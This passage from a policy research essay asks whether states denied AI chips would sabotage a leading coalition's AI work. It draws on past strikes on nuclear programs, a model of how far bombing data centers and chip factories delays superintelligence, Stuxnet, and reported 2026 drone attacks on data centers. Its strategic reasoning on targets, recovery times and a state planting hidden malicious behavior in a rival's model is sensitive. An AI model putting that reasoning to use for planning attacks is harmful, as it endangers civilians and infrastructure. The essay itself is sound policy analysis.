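| Iraq on Iran's Bushehr power plant | From 1984 | War | Comparable |
| United States on Iraqi sites, with Britain in 1998 | 1991, 1993, 1998 | War and later enforcement | Stronger |
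| Iraq on Israel's Dimona facility | 1991 | War | Weaker |
| Israel on a Syrian reactor | 2007 | Peacetime raid | Stronger |
| Israel and the United States on Iranian sites | June 2025 | Short war that Israel began | Stronger |

The attacker was clearly weaker in only one of these eight cases, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during a war it was losing. The missiles came nowhere near the target. Other governments considered attacks but dropped the plans. Libya wanted to hit Dimona in retaliation for Israel's 1981 raid but could not get help from Iraq or the Soviet Union. Pakistan considered striking Indian nuclear sites in 1984, when India was considering a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona during the 1967 crisis, though few would have called Egypt clearly weaker than Israel before the war. So weaker states have mostly considered attacking in revenge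 or during a crisis that had already begun.

The stronger side did not always attack either. John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and American officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against China's facilities or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. The United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority and faced a hostile government, yet it let China test a bomb in 1964, partly because officials thought the military consequences of an attack would be too severe. An excluded state would usually be in a worse position to attack the coalition than Kennedy was to attack China.

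Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested what makes attacks on nuclear sites more likely, using all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states carried out such attacks or seriously considered them. Attacks were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the states' foreign policy interests diverged. According to a record of replications, another team later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for earlier conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the explanation behind it.

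The study found that fear of retaliation did not deter attackers, but this probably does not apply to sabotage against a coalition that includes the United States. If it did, the coalition's threats to punish sabotage might achieve little. The dataset covers attacks on states without nuclear weapons, which usually could not retaliate very hard, and such a coalition could do far more damage in return than Iraq or Syria could. Fuhrmann's later survey also lists the likely consequences of an attack as one reason why the United States did not attack China and North Korea.

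Past violence between two states may be a better guide to whether one will attack the other. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, both by Israel against countries it had fought in several wars. They apparently treated the American strikes on Iraq in the 1990s as part of a continuing conflict. They judged an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, largely because Iran had never fought Israel or the United States in an open war. Israel and Iran first exchanged direct missile fire in 2024, and the attack came the following year, which is roughly what we would expect if past violence makes an attack more likely.

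By this measure, a state at war with a coalition member or its close partner is much more dangerous than one that is merely losing an economic contest. The United States and China fought in Korea in the early 1950s but have not fought a war since. Iran has fought the United States recently. Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers in October 2026 also took place during a war.

Some limits of the comparison make sabotage look less likely than it is. Weak states may have wanted to attack but been unable to. Fuhrmann mentions Zambia, which might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed the facilities alone. Hacking and cheap drones have since made some attacks possible for poorer states. Records of military strikes also omit most covert sabotage, which an excluded state would probably try first.

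Recent strikes may also have weakened the taboo. The Soufan Center (2025) warned that nuclear-armed powers could use the American bombing of Iran as a precedent to justify preventive attacks. Russia could cite the bombing if it struck a data center, though it has usually acted without a precedent.

A successful attack can also make the target try harder. After the 1981 raid on Osiraq, Iraq began a far more focused effort to build a bomb, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, and was close to success when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. A coalition that had paused its own training might respond to sabotage by resuming it, and the sabotage would then have caused the race that the excluded state feared.

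### What else the state could do

A state denied chips would choose sabotage only if it seemed better than the alternatives, and states that lacked a critical technology have usually chosen something else. The Soviet Union, China and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons without sabotaging the states that refused to share the technology. The Soviet Union, facing an American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, stole the design of the bomb and built its own. When the Soviet Union stopped helping China's nuclear program around 1960, China continued alone. Pakistan relied on centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands and on parts it bought through front companies.

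Japan is the important counterexample. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off the oil that Japan's navy and economy needed. In December Japan attacked American, British and Dutch territory, partly to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Its leaders knew that American industry was much larger than Japan's, but they felt they had to fight before their oil reserves ran out.

Chips, unlike oil, are not used up, so a state denied new ones falls behind gradually instead of coming to a halt. It might still think it had to act quickly if it believed the coalition was about to start an intelligence recursion. Another difference is that Japan attacked to get the oil itself. The closest equivalent would be an attempt to capture Taiwan's chip factories, as in the exercise Time describes, and the attempt could easily stop the factories from working.

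Theft is the most obvious alternative to sabotage. Chip denial makes a stolen model less useful, but stolen research can show a state how to get more out of the chips it has. Theft is also much less likely than sabotage to start a war. A state that is stealing successfully has good reason not to sabotage the data center, because an insider who damages a training run risks exposure and may never steal anything again.

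Smuggling and domestic production probably would not bring China close to the United States in the next few years, but even slow progress gives its government something to lose by choosing sabotage. Russia has a much smaller chip industry, so it has less reason to wait.

China has already used trade retaliation to regain access to AI chips without sabotage. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some carmakers soon had to stop production. In July the American government agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip it had blocked that spring, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the talks over magnets. China could use the same leverage against a full cutoff, although the coalition would surely resist harder if it believed that the chips could lead to human extinction. Russia has little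 trade left with the West to threaten. Iran's strongest economic weapon is closing the Strait of Hormuz, which would itself be an act of force.

China could also bargain. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that AI was among the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. But the coalition might break its promises once it was far ahead. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it much richer and stronger.

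An excluded state can steal, smuggle, build factories and negotiate all at once, and each of these could give it more AI or a better deal. Sabotage works mainly by slowing the coalition down, and if the coalition catches the state wrecking a training run, the state may lose both the negotiations and its trade with the coalition. China would be risking a great deal, but Russia and Iran would be risking less because sanctions have already taken most of what the coalition could threaten to withdraw.

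## How long could sabotage delay a rival's AI?

An excluded state willing to attack still has to decide whether the time gained is worth the risk. Delaney counts Chinese attacks as successful only if they delay American AI by at least six months. Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to hold for some years, while Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a determined state. No state is publicly known to have halted a rival's frontier training run, so the evidence comes mostly from a model of kinetic attacks and the history of Stuxnet.

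### A model of kinetic attacks

One quantitative model estimates how far destroying AI chips would set back the United States or China on the way to superintelligence. It starts with the "effective compute" a developer would need to reach two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: AI that surpasses human AI researchers, and superintelligence. Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic the chips perform, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the arithmetic, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

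The next input is a forecast of how much computing power each country will have. It combines a projection of world supply with Epoch AI's data on how computing power is divided among countries and across sites. China's share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States partly succeeds in restricting legal imports, smuggling and rented access. The last input is a formula for how computing power speeds up software research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas and to run the AI systems that help them.

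The author then removes some of the chips on a chosen date and measures how much later the country reaches each milestone. There are three scenarios, and the first has two versions.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50–90% of existing computing power, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain only | The main chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
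| Medium | Data centers and chip factories together | Not much more peak delay, but later attacks still work |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new capacity every month | By far the most effective |

The author estimates an overall delay of roughly one to five years, though the length depends heavily on when the attack comes. In one run, the attacker cut the leading laboratory's present and future computing power by 90% and hit the supply chain. This delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years if the attack came early, but by only six months if it came just before the work was complete. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years from an attack in the last year of development.

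The timing is awkward for MAIM because the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, fully autonomous AI research, would come late in development. A state that waited for a rival to cross it would have the best justification for an attack, but the attack would cause the least delay. An attack several years earlier would cause a longer delay, but the attacker would have little evidence that the rival's project was dangerous.

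The author expects even the late attack to involve several dozen targets, counting large data centers and the supply chain, and calls that figure conservative because a single site may contain several buildings that an attacker would have to destroy separately. That is fewer than the hundreds of targets Mazarr has in mind, but far more than a government could present as a limited warning. The model gives a state little reason to expect that a handful of strikes could gain several years. If they could, the state might combine them with an offer to negotiate and hope to avoid a full-scale war.

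### How quickly new chips replace the old

Attacks on data centers alone achieve little because the industry is growing so fast. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's total computing capacity doubles every nine months, and that an attacker destroys 90% of it in a day while new chips keep arriving on schedule.

If the old capacity is 1, the attack leaves 0.1, and after *t* months the new chips have added 2^(t/9) − 1. The total is back to 1 when 2^(t/9) = 1.9, which takes 9 × log2(1.9), or about 8 months. If the attacker destroys only 50%, recovery takes 9 × log2(1.5), or about 5 months. Destroying 90% instead of 50% therefore adds only about three months of delay.

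The country would still be behind schedule at that point, since without the attack it would have had 1.9 times its old capacity after 8 months. After 18 months it would be about three months behind, with 3.1 times its old capacity instead of 4 times, but after three years it would be less than a month behind.

Slower growth would make the attack more useful. If capacity doubled only every 18 months, a country that lost 90% would need almost 17 months to regain its original capacity. If new supply stopped, the loss would be permanent. This is why the supply chain matters so much in the model, and why the attacker returns every month in the maximal scenario.

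A state denied chips is close to the case of permanent loss, because it would have to smuggle or make replacements for any chips destroyed, while the coalition could order them. If the two sides attacked each other's data centers, the excluded state would take much longer to recover. However, it would have less reason than China has today to spare the chip factories in Taiwan. The model's author points out that China would damage its own AI industry by attacking them, because it depends heavily on Nvidia chips. A state that received none of those chips would not face that loss.

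### Concentrating the chips that survive

A government can also offset an attack by changing how the country uses its remaining chips. Before an attack, many companies share the country's chips, and much of the work is for customers. In the model, the government gives the leading laboratory nine-tenths of the surviving capacity and of everything built later, and the laboratory uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike.

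After a weaker attack, the leading project can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. Suppose the leading company owns a quarter of the country's capacity. The model assumes that 37% of the company's computing power goes to customers, which leaves about 16% of the national total for its research. If an attacker destroys half of the country's chips and the company then gets nine-tenths of the rest, it has 45% of the original total for research, nearly three times as much as before. With these numbers, the attacker would have to destroy more than 82% of the country's capacity to leave the company worse off the day after the attack.

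The author worries that a state could accidentally cause this. For instance, China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI and frighten the US government into giving one laboratory most of the country's chips.

The nine-tenths figure is probably too high for a government that has suffered only a blockade. Taking that many chips would shut down services that businesses and hospitals use, and the chips' owners would fight it in court. The chips would also be scattered over many sites, which would make them less efficient for a single training run. A government whose data centers had just been bombed would face much less resistance.

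### What software does to the delay

The delay to a rival's AI can differ from the time it takes to replace its chips. After a data center is bombed, the developers still have what they learned, and if they keep copies of their models elsewhere, they can use those models to help with the remaining research. But they lose months of experiments, which delays some of the discoveries those experiments would have produced.

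A separate calculation, also using the AI Futures Project's model, estimates that AI progress would slow about sixfold if a leading company permanently lost 90% of the computing power it uses for research. There is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold mainly because research does not slow in proportion to the number of chips lost.

Later attacks cause less delay because they slow only the work that remains. If a project had a year of work left, a sixfold slowdown would make that work take six years, a delay of five years. If it had three months left, the same slowdown would add 15 months. Both figures overstate what a single attack could do, because they assume that the rival never repairs or replaces the lost chips.

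Researchers disagree about how much AI progress will depend on chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the possibility that AI systems will improve their own algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. One of the strongest objections is that testing new algorithms takes a great deal of computing power, so progress would stall without more chips. If the objection is right, destroying chips would cause a longer delay than if software could keep improving without them. Even the coalition's own researchers do not know whether it is right, so an excluded state would have to guess before it attacked.

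### How far to trust the model

The model's most important assumption is the political one that the victim keeps racing and pays whatever it takes to build new data centers on the original schedule. The author concedes that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for buildings that a foreign military had just shown it could destroy. The government might pay instead, but probably after some delay. If the victim's leaders decided to slow down, the delay could be far longer than five years. The model therefore covers the hardest case for MAIM, in which the attacker has to stop a rival that refuses to give in.

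The forecast also covers only chips. An attacker might do more lasting damage to the electricity supply, or drive away the researchers, and the results include neither effect. The forecast assumes that companies will keep putting most of their chips in a few very large sites. If they spread out, as *Against racing to AGI* expects them to eventually, there would be more targets. The results also depend heavily on a fast feedback loop between AI and AI research, which nobody has yet observed in full.

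For these reasons, the range of one to five years is best read as a rough estimate of the delay. It still casts doubt on any plan to hold back a great power indefinitely by bombing its data centers. The author reaches the same conclusion and suggests more research into whether milder measures, such as cyberattacks or economic sanctions, could work as deterrents instead.

Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that they ask for a delay of only a few years. But the years after an attack might be worth less than the same number of peaceful years. The victim would probably move its AI work into protected sites under military control and look for ways to use AI against the attacker. Its laboratories would be less inclined to spend the extra time making AI safe. The attack would also give the victim a good reason to dominate the attacker, even if the attacker had acted out of fear of being dominated.

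### What hackers could do to a training run

Hacking is cheaper than bombing and much less likely to start a war. The strike model doesn't include hacking, and estimates of how long it could delay a rival are mostly informed guesses.

When hackers degrade a model's training, the developer can restore an earlier copy and lose only the work done since the interference began, plus the time spent finding the cause. If the interference went unnoticed for two months and the investigation took three weeks, the loss would be under three months. To reach Delaney's threshold of six months, the attacker would have to stay hidden for most of that time or succeed more than once. The developer would lose more time if it could not tell when the interference had started, because it would not know which copies to trust.

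Doubts about a model could also delay its use after an attack has ended. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious behavior in an American model, or merely say that it had. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work, which it would have to do to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A false claim would take almost no effort, but it would probably not work many times, and it might not work at all unless China had shown that it could get into the laboratory.

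An attacker usually loses its access when the developer discovers the intrusion. The developer fixes the flaw the hackers used, and after a few serious incidents it might disconnect its most important computers from outside networks, divide its staff into separate teams and screen them more carefully. The first attack is therefore likely to be the most successful. This is a particular problem for a state that wants leverage, because even a small demonstration could leave it unable to do more damage.

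### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet is the best-documented attempt to delay a state's strategic program by destroying its equipment with malware. Its main developers, the United States and Israel, spent years on planning and simulation before the malware reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025). The malware damaged the centrifuges while showing the operators old readings that looked normal, and the plant's managers blamed human error.

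Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated the damage from international inspectors' reports. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, soon after the number at the plant peaked at 8,692. This fits the MIRI essay's figure of about 11%. Officials close to the inspectors said that as many as 10% of these machines could fail in an ordinary year. If Stuxnet was responsible, it caused roughly a year's worth of normal breakdowns in a few months.

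The plant kept enriching uranium. Its output rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and then held steady, though far below what the centrifuges' designers had intended. One group of centrifuges had not fully recovered by August 2010. Albright and colleagues conclude that Stuxnet failed if its makers wanted to destroy the whole plant quickly, but may have worked for a while if they wanted to do limited damage without getting caught.

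Other researchers think Stuxnet achieved less. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have benefited Iran. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, thinks Stuxnet slowed enrichment only temporarily at best. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. That growth rules out a long halt in enrichment, though Iran might have enriched even more without Stuxnet.

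A similar attack on AI chips might achieve even less. If malware destroyed 11% of a country's AI chips, and capacity doubled every nine months as in the earlier illustration, new supply would make up the loss in about six weeks. The coalition could also buy replacements openly, whereas Iran relied on smuggling for much of its equipment. The delay would probably be longer than six weeks, though, because developers would have to shut down and check many undamaged machines.

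Stuxnet also shows why hidden attacks tend to be weak. Aanonsen summarizes cyber conflict researcher Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. A fast or very destructive operation is harder to control, and a careful one takes years. Maschmeyer expects most cyber operations to be too slow, too mild or too unreliable to be of much strategic use.

Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, accepts that these trade-offs exist but thinks Maschmeyer's conclusion reflects how cautious states have been so far. Hackers can attack many systems at once, and repeated operations can add up. A government that feared for its survival might take risks that others have avoided, and a state that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence would have that fear. But taking more risks would not solve the problem of lost access, and a reckless attack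 would be easier to notice. On present evidence, hackers could quite plausibly delay a leading laboratory by weeks or a few months. A delay of more than six months would require unusual luck or a long series of successes.

### Who could reach the coalition's data centers

A state can attack a distant data center through hackers or through employees who work for its intelligence service, and the main limit is skill. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and a spy with that access might be able to do damage too. Russia's intelligence services also have very good hackers. A smaller state would probably find it much harder to keep up a hidden campaign. Lindsay concludes from Stuxnet that cyberweapons are so complicated to build that they slightly strengthen powerful states against weaker ones, which is evidence against the idea that an excluded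 state can use hacking to make up for its weakness elsewhere.

Agents can also do physical damage. Delaney mentions that China could secretly hire American criminals to damage a data center or its connections. In June 2025 Ukraine hit bombers at Russian air bases thousands of kilometers from the front with small drones it had smuggled into the country, which shows that a state can strike deep inside a large country without long-range missiles. Small teams could interrupt work at one or two sites, but they could hardly destroy several dozen, and the police would be looking for them after the first attack.

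China's long-range missiles can reach any data center in the United States, but Delaney thinks China might be especially reluctant to use them because Washington could mistake them for nuclear missiles. China's shorter-range conventional missiles can hit Taiwan, Japan and the US territory of Guam. The strike model's author considers a preemptive Chinese attack on American AI almost infeasible, because China would need to destroy many more targets than the United States would and its armed forces are less able to operate far from home.

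The main obstacle to a missile attack on several dozen American sites would be the prospect of American retaliation, possibly before the missiles had landed. An attack that large would get through American missile defenses. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts 44 interceptors that each have a 55% chance of hitting a long-range missile. If the misses are independent, the United States would have to fire four interceptors to be about 96% sure of stopping one missile, so it would run out after 11 missiles.

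Russia has more options. American commanders have warned for years that Russian bombers and submarines could hit North America with conventional cruise missiles, which would be somewhat less likely to look like the start of a nuclear war. Russia's shorter-range weapons cover most of Europe. But it has used many of its missiles in Ukraine, and a campaign against dozens of American sites would use up a large share of the rest.

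A state such as Iran has missiles that can reach the neighboring Gulf countries where American companies run data centers, but not the United States. The three largest AI data centers are all in the United States, so attacks on allied territory would mostly punish the coalition rather than delay its most advanced work. That would change if the coalition moved much of its training abroad, for example to find cheaper electricity.

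An attacker could avoid most of these limits by using nuclear weapons. Delaney estimates that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could set its AI development back by years. Russia and China could both do this, and the United States probably could not stop every missile. But it would be a nuclear attack on the whole country, and an American president might well respond to it as one.

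A threat might still be useful to a state that never meant to carry it out. The strike model's author imagines a nuclear power with no AI infrastructure of its own threatening both American and Chinese projects so that it can bargain while it still has some leverage. Russia comes closest to that description. Its threat would depend much more on the fear of nuclear war than on the damage to AI, since both rivals could expect to rebuild their data centers within a few years if they survived the war.

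## What the attacks on data centers in 2026 show

In 2026, three governments attacked data centers, mostly with drones, in wars they were already fighting. Iran struck Amazon sites in the Gulf in March and April. Russia stepped up attacks on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September, and Ukraine hit Russian ones in October. These are the first sustained attacks of this kind. The United States denies advanced chips to two of the three attackers, Iran and Russia.

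| Dates in 2026 | Attacker | Targets | Main reported effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Iran | Two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain | Some customer data lost for good, two sites mostly offline six months later |
| April | Iran | Amazon in Bahrain again | Major disruption to services |
| From mid-September | Russia | At least six data centers in Ukraine | Households without internet, television channels off the air |
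| October 8, 9 and 11 | Ukraine | Yandex sites at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir | Outages across Russia, nearly 3% of customers' cloud data lost |
| October 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank site at Balakovo | No disruption, according to the bank |
| October 18 | Ukraine | A St. Petersburg site serving the social network VKontakte | Extent of damage undisclosed |

### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran sent swarms of drones at American data centers in the Gulf, according to *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article. The drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the fire suppression did further harm, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Tangermann (2026),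 in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon in Bahrain again in April.

Amazon groups its data centers into "availability zones" so that a service can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes damaged several zones, which Amazon said was more than its regional services could withstand. On September 15 Amazon said it could not restore the data and computing resources that customers had kept only at two of the sites. Most customers had recovered by then, using backups or copies in other regions.

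The buildings took longer to repair. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, one site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for finishing the repairs.

Iran has continued to threaten such targets. In March its Revolutionary Guards declared the regional facilities of 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Intel, legitimate targets, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables that connect them would be targets if fighting resumed. Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus planned near Abu Dhabi.

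### Russia, Ukraine and the Yandex supercomputers

The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, thinks Russia turned to Ukrainian data centers because it was doing badly on the battlefield and wanted "alternative defeat mechanisms", according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*. A strike on September 23 cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, counts at least six damaged data centers in Ukraine.

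How much the attacks disrupted services depended heavily on backups. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two strikes on Kyiv office buildings a day apart. The first damaged a data center owned by Datagroup, which kept all its services running from other sites. The second forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down, and several television channels went off the air.

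Russia's Defense Ministry justified the strikes by saying that the Ukrainian sites handled intelligence data for Ukraine's armed forces. According to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026), the ministry also said that two of them, run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, gave Ukrainian troops high-speed internet.

Ukraine responded in October by hitting three of Yandex's six data centers within four days. Together they have a capacity of about 115 megawatts. The Kaluga data center accounts for 63 of those megawatts and covers 1.4 million square feet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Russians had trouble paying for things, ordering taxis and reading their email, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings.

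The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the sites at about 11% of Russia's data center capacity. If that figure covers the three Yandex sites, Russia has about 1,050 megawatts of data center capacity. That is roughly the capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, though the two figures may measure power slightly differently.

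Sasovo and Vladimir also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company uses to train language models. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) thought fire and smoke had probably done serious damage, and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

On October 26, however, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an obvious interest in playing down its losses, but it also said that the machines would go back to training models, and customers would eventually notice if they did not. Russian AI therefore probably lost some months of computing to the strikes rather than the chips themselves, a smaller setback than the Council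 on Foreign Relations and others expected in the first days.

The strike on Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the other main developer of Russian AI, may have had a different purpose. Russian state media reported in 2024 that the Balakovo site would house the country's most powerful supercomputer, due to start operating in 2027. *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report published by KSL, describes the October attacks as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions.

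President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a simpler explanation, telling reporters "We always respond in kind" and pointing out that Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers first. A single strike can serve both purposes. But destroying a site that will not run its main machine until next year does little immediate harm, so Balakovo is the closest thing so far to an attack on a state's future AI.

The press seems to have reported no further strikes on data centers in November or early December.

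### Easy to hit, slow to repair

The attacks confirm that data centers are easy to damage. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that even a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting harm. Yandex had practiced for losing one data center, but not for losing three in a week. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said that Russia has too few air defenses for so large a country.

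News reports probably make such attacks look more reliable than they are, because they rarely cover drones that fail to reach their targets. Russia said it shot down 129 Ukrainian drones in one night in late September, according to Xinhua's *Russia strikes 2 Kiev data centers, missile depot in overnight attack* (2026). Nobody outside the two armed forces knows how many drones Ukraine sent for each one that hit a data center.

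Services came back much faster than equipment. By November 11 Yandex had restored most of its services, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex recovered 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud and permanently lost the rest, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

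An AI developer would fare somewhere in between. It could keep copies of its models elsewhere, as careful cloud customers do with their data. But few other sites have enough spare chips for a frontier training run, while an online shop needs only a few servers, which it can rent in another region within hours. If the developer's main site were offline for six months, it might lose much of that time.

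Amazon's Gulf sites were offline for longer than Delaney's six-month threshold. But that threshold applies to a delay in American AI as a whole, and damage to one site would not cause so long a delay while other companies kept working. The Gulf repairs may also be unusually slow. A company would presumably rebuild faster in Indiana than in the Gulf, where it has little reason to rush new equipment into a building that Iran might hit again.

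Chip denial makes repairs harder but is not the only reason they are slow. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, and it still needed more than six months for repairs. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Russian companies also expected prices for servers and cloud services to rise, partly because the strikes had left the country short of computing capacity.

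Allies can also help a state withstand attacks on its data centers. Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage from Russian strikes. Russia requires companies to store data in the country, so Yandex had to look for spare capacity among its Russian competitors. A coalition could spread its models and backups across several member states, while an excluded state would have fewer places to put them.

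### Retaliation and blame

The states behind these attacks were open about them, so the attacks are no guide to hidden sabotage. Russia's Defense Ministry announced its strikes, Zelensky confirmed Ukraine's, and Iran published its list of targets.

Ukraine retaliated against Russian data centers about two weeks after the heaviest Russian strikes on its own. It did more damage than it had suffered, at least to commercial services. But these attacks were a small part of the war and did not noticeably escalate it, because each side was already bombing the other's refineries, power stations and ports.

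It is unclear whether the retaliation deterred Russia. Neither side appears to have struck a data center since October, perhaps because both governments decided they had too much to lose, or because they moved on to targets that matter more in winter. Zelensky said in October that the Russian attacks were continuing even as Ukraine hit back.

Iran responded to the bombing of its territory by attacking an American company's property in neighboring countries, because it could not reach the United States.

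None of the attacks won a visible concession. The American war with Iran was still going on in mid-September, six months after the first strikes on Amazon. In Russia, some commentators blamed Yandex for failing to protect its sites and praised Sberbank, which reported no disruption. Putin had signed a decree in August that lets the state take over the management of poorly protected facilities. Yandex changed its terms of service to exclude liability for outages caused by drones. A state that uses sabotage as leverage may find that its victims demand better air defenses instead of a change in policy. The attacks are a weak test of such leverage, however, because the attackers had not asked for anything as specific as a chip license.

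The Russian case also shows that an excluded state can have something comparable to lose. Russia has no frontier AI, but its banks, shops and courts depend on ordinary data centers as much as any other country's do. If a state denied chips attacked the coalition's data centers, the coalition could retaliate in kind even if that state had no AI laboratories.

### How hosts and investors reacted

The strongest reaction came from the United Arab Emirates, which had spent years persuading Washington to sell it the best AI chips. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government is quietly revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The campus would be the largest AI site outside the United States. Its first phase, which costs $30 billion, includes a 1-gigawatt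 cluster that would rival the biggest American sites of 2026.

The UAE government now intends to build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of the single campus of about ten square miles that it originally planned, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). The first phase should go ahead roughly on schedule with extra protection, while the later phases will probably be spread around the country, 财联社 reports. Officials are considering air defenses, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42, the Emirati company in charge of construction, said only that work was on schedule and that it was keeping the details under review.

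Investors have become more careful but have not left. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the campus, but by mid-September it had not signed a lease, though the war may not be the only reason. Insurance against war damage in the Gulf has become more expensive. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the region. The redesign became public three months later, but it does not contradict them, since the Emirates is still building and has only changed how it does so.

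Iran has thus affected a frontier-scale AI project without hitting it. The delay and extra cost may be modest. But a government that simply wants a safe building has responded to an attack by hardening it, which Hendrycks and colleagues hoped states would avoid. If other hosts do the same, agreements to leave data centers exposed will be much harder to reach. Companies might also decide to keep their most important training in the United States, beyond the range of Iran's missiles, which would leave Iran with less to threaten.

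Yandex's losses were more immediate. In late October, it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. It also had to help customers move their data to competing cloud companies, and some of those customers may never come back.

### What the law of armed conflict allows

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Russia, Ukraine, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are parties to it. The United States and Iran never ratified it, but customary law binds them to its basic principles.

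An attacker may lawfully aim only at military objectives. A building counts as one only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A data center that serves both an army and the public can meet this definition. Most lawyers would then treat the building as a lawful target, unless the attacker could hit the military part separately. But the attacker has to cancel the strike if it expects the harm to civilians and their property to be excessive compared with the military advantage. It also has to take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

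Lawyers disagree about which kinds of harm count. Deaths in a hospital that loses its records probably count if the attacker could foresee them, while late taxis and missing emails probably do not. Many lawyers think that wiping civilian data is not damage to an "object" in the treaty's sense. Under that view, the files of Yandex's and Amazon's customers would have little protection. Others think this view makes no sense because so much of civilian life depends on data.

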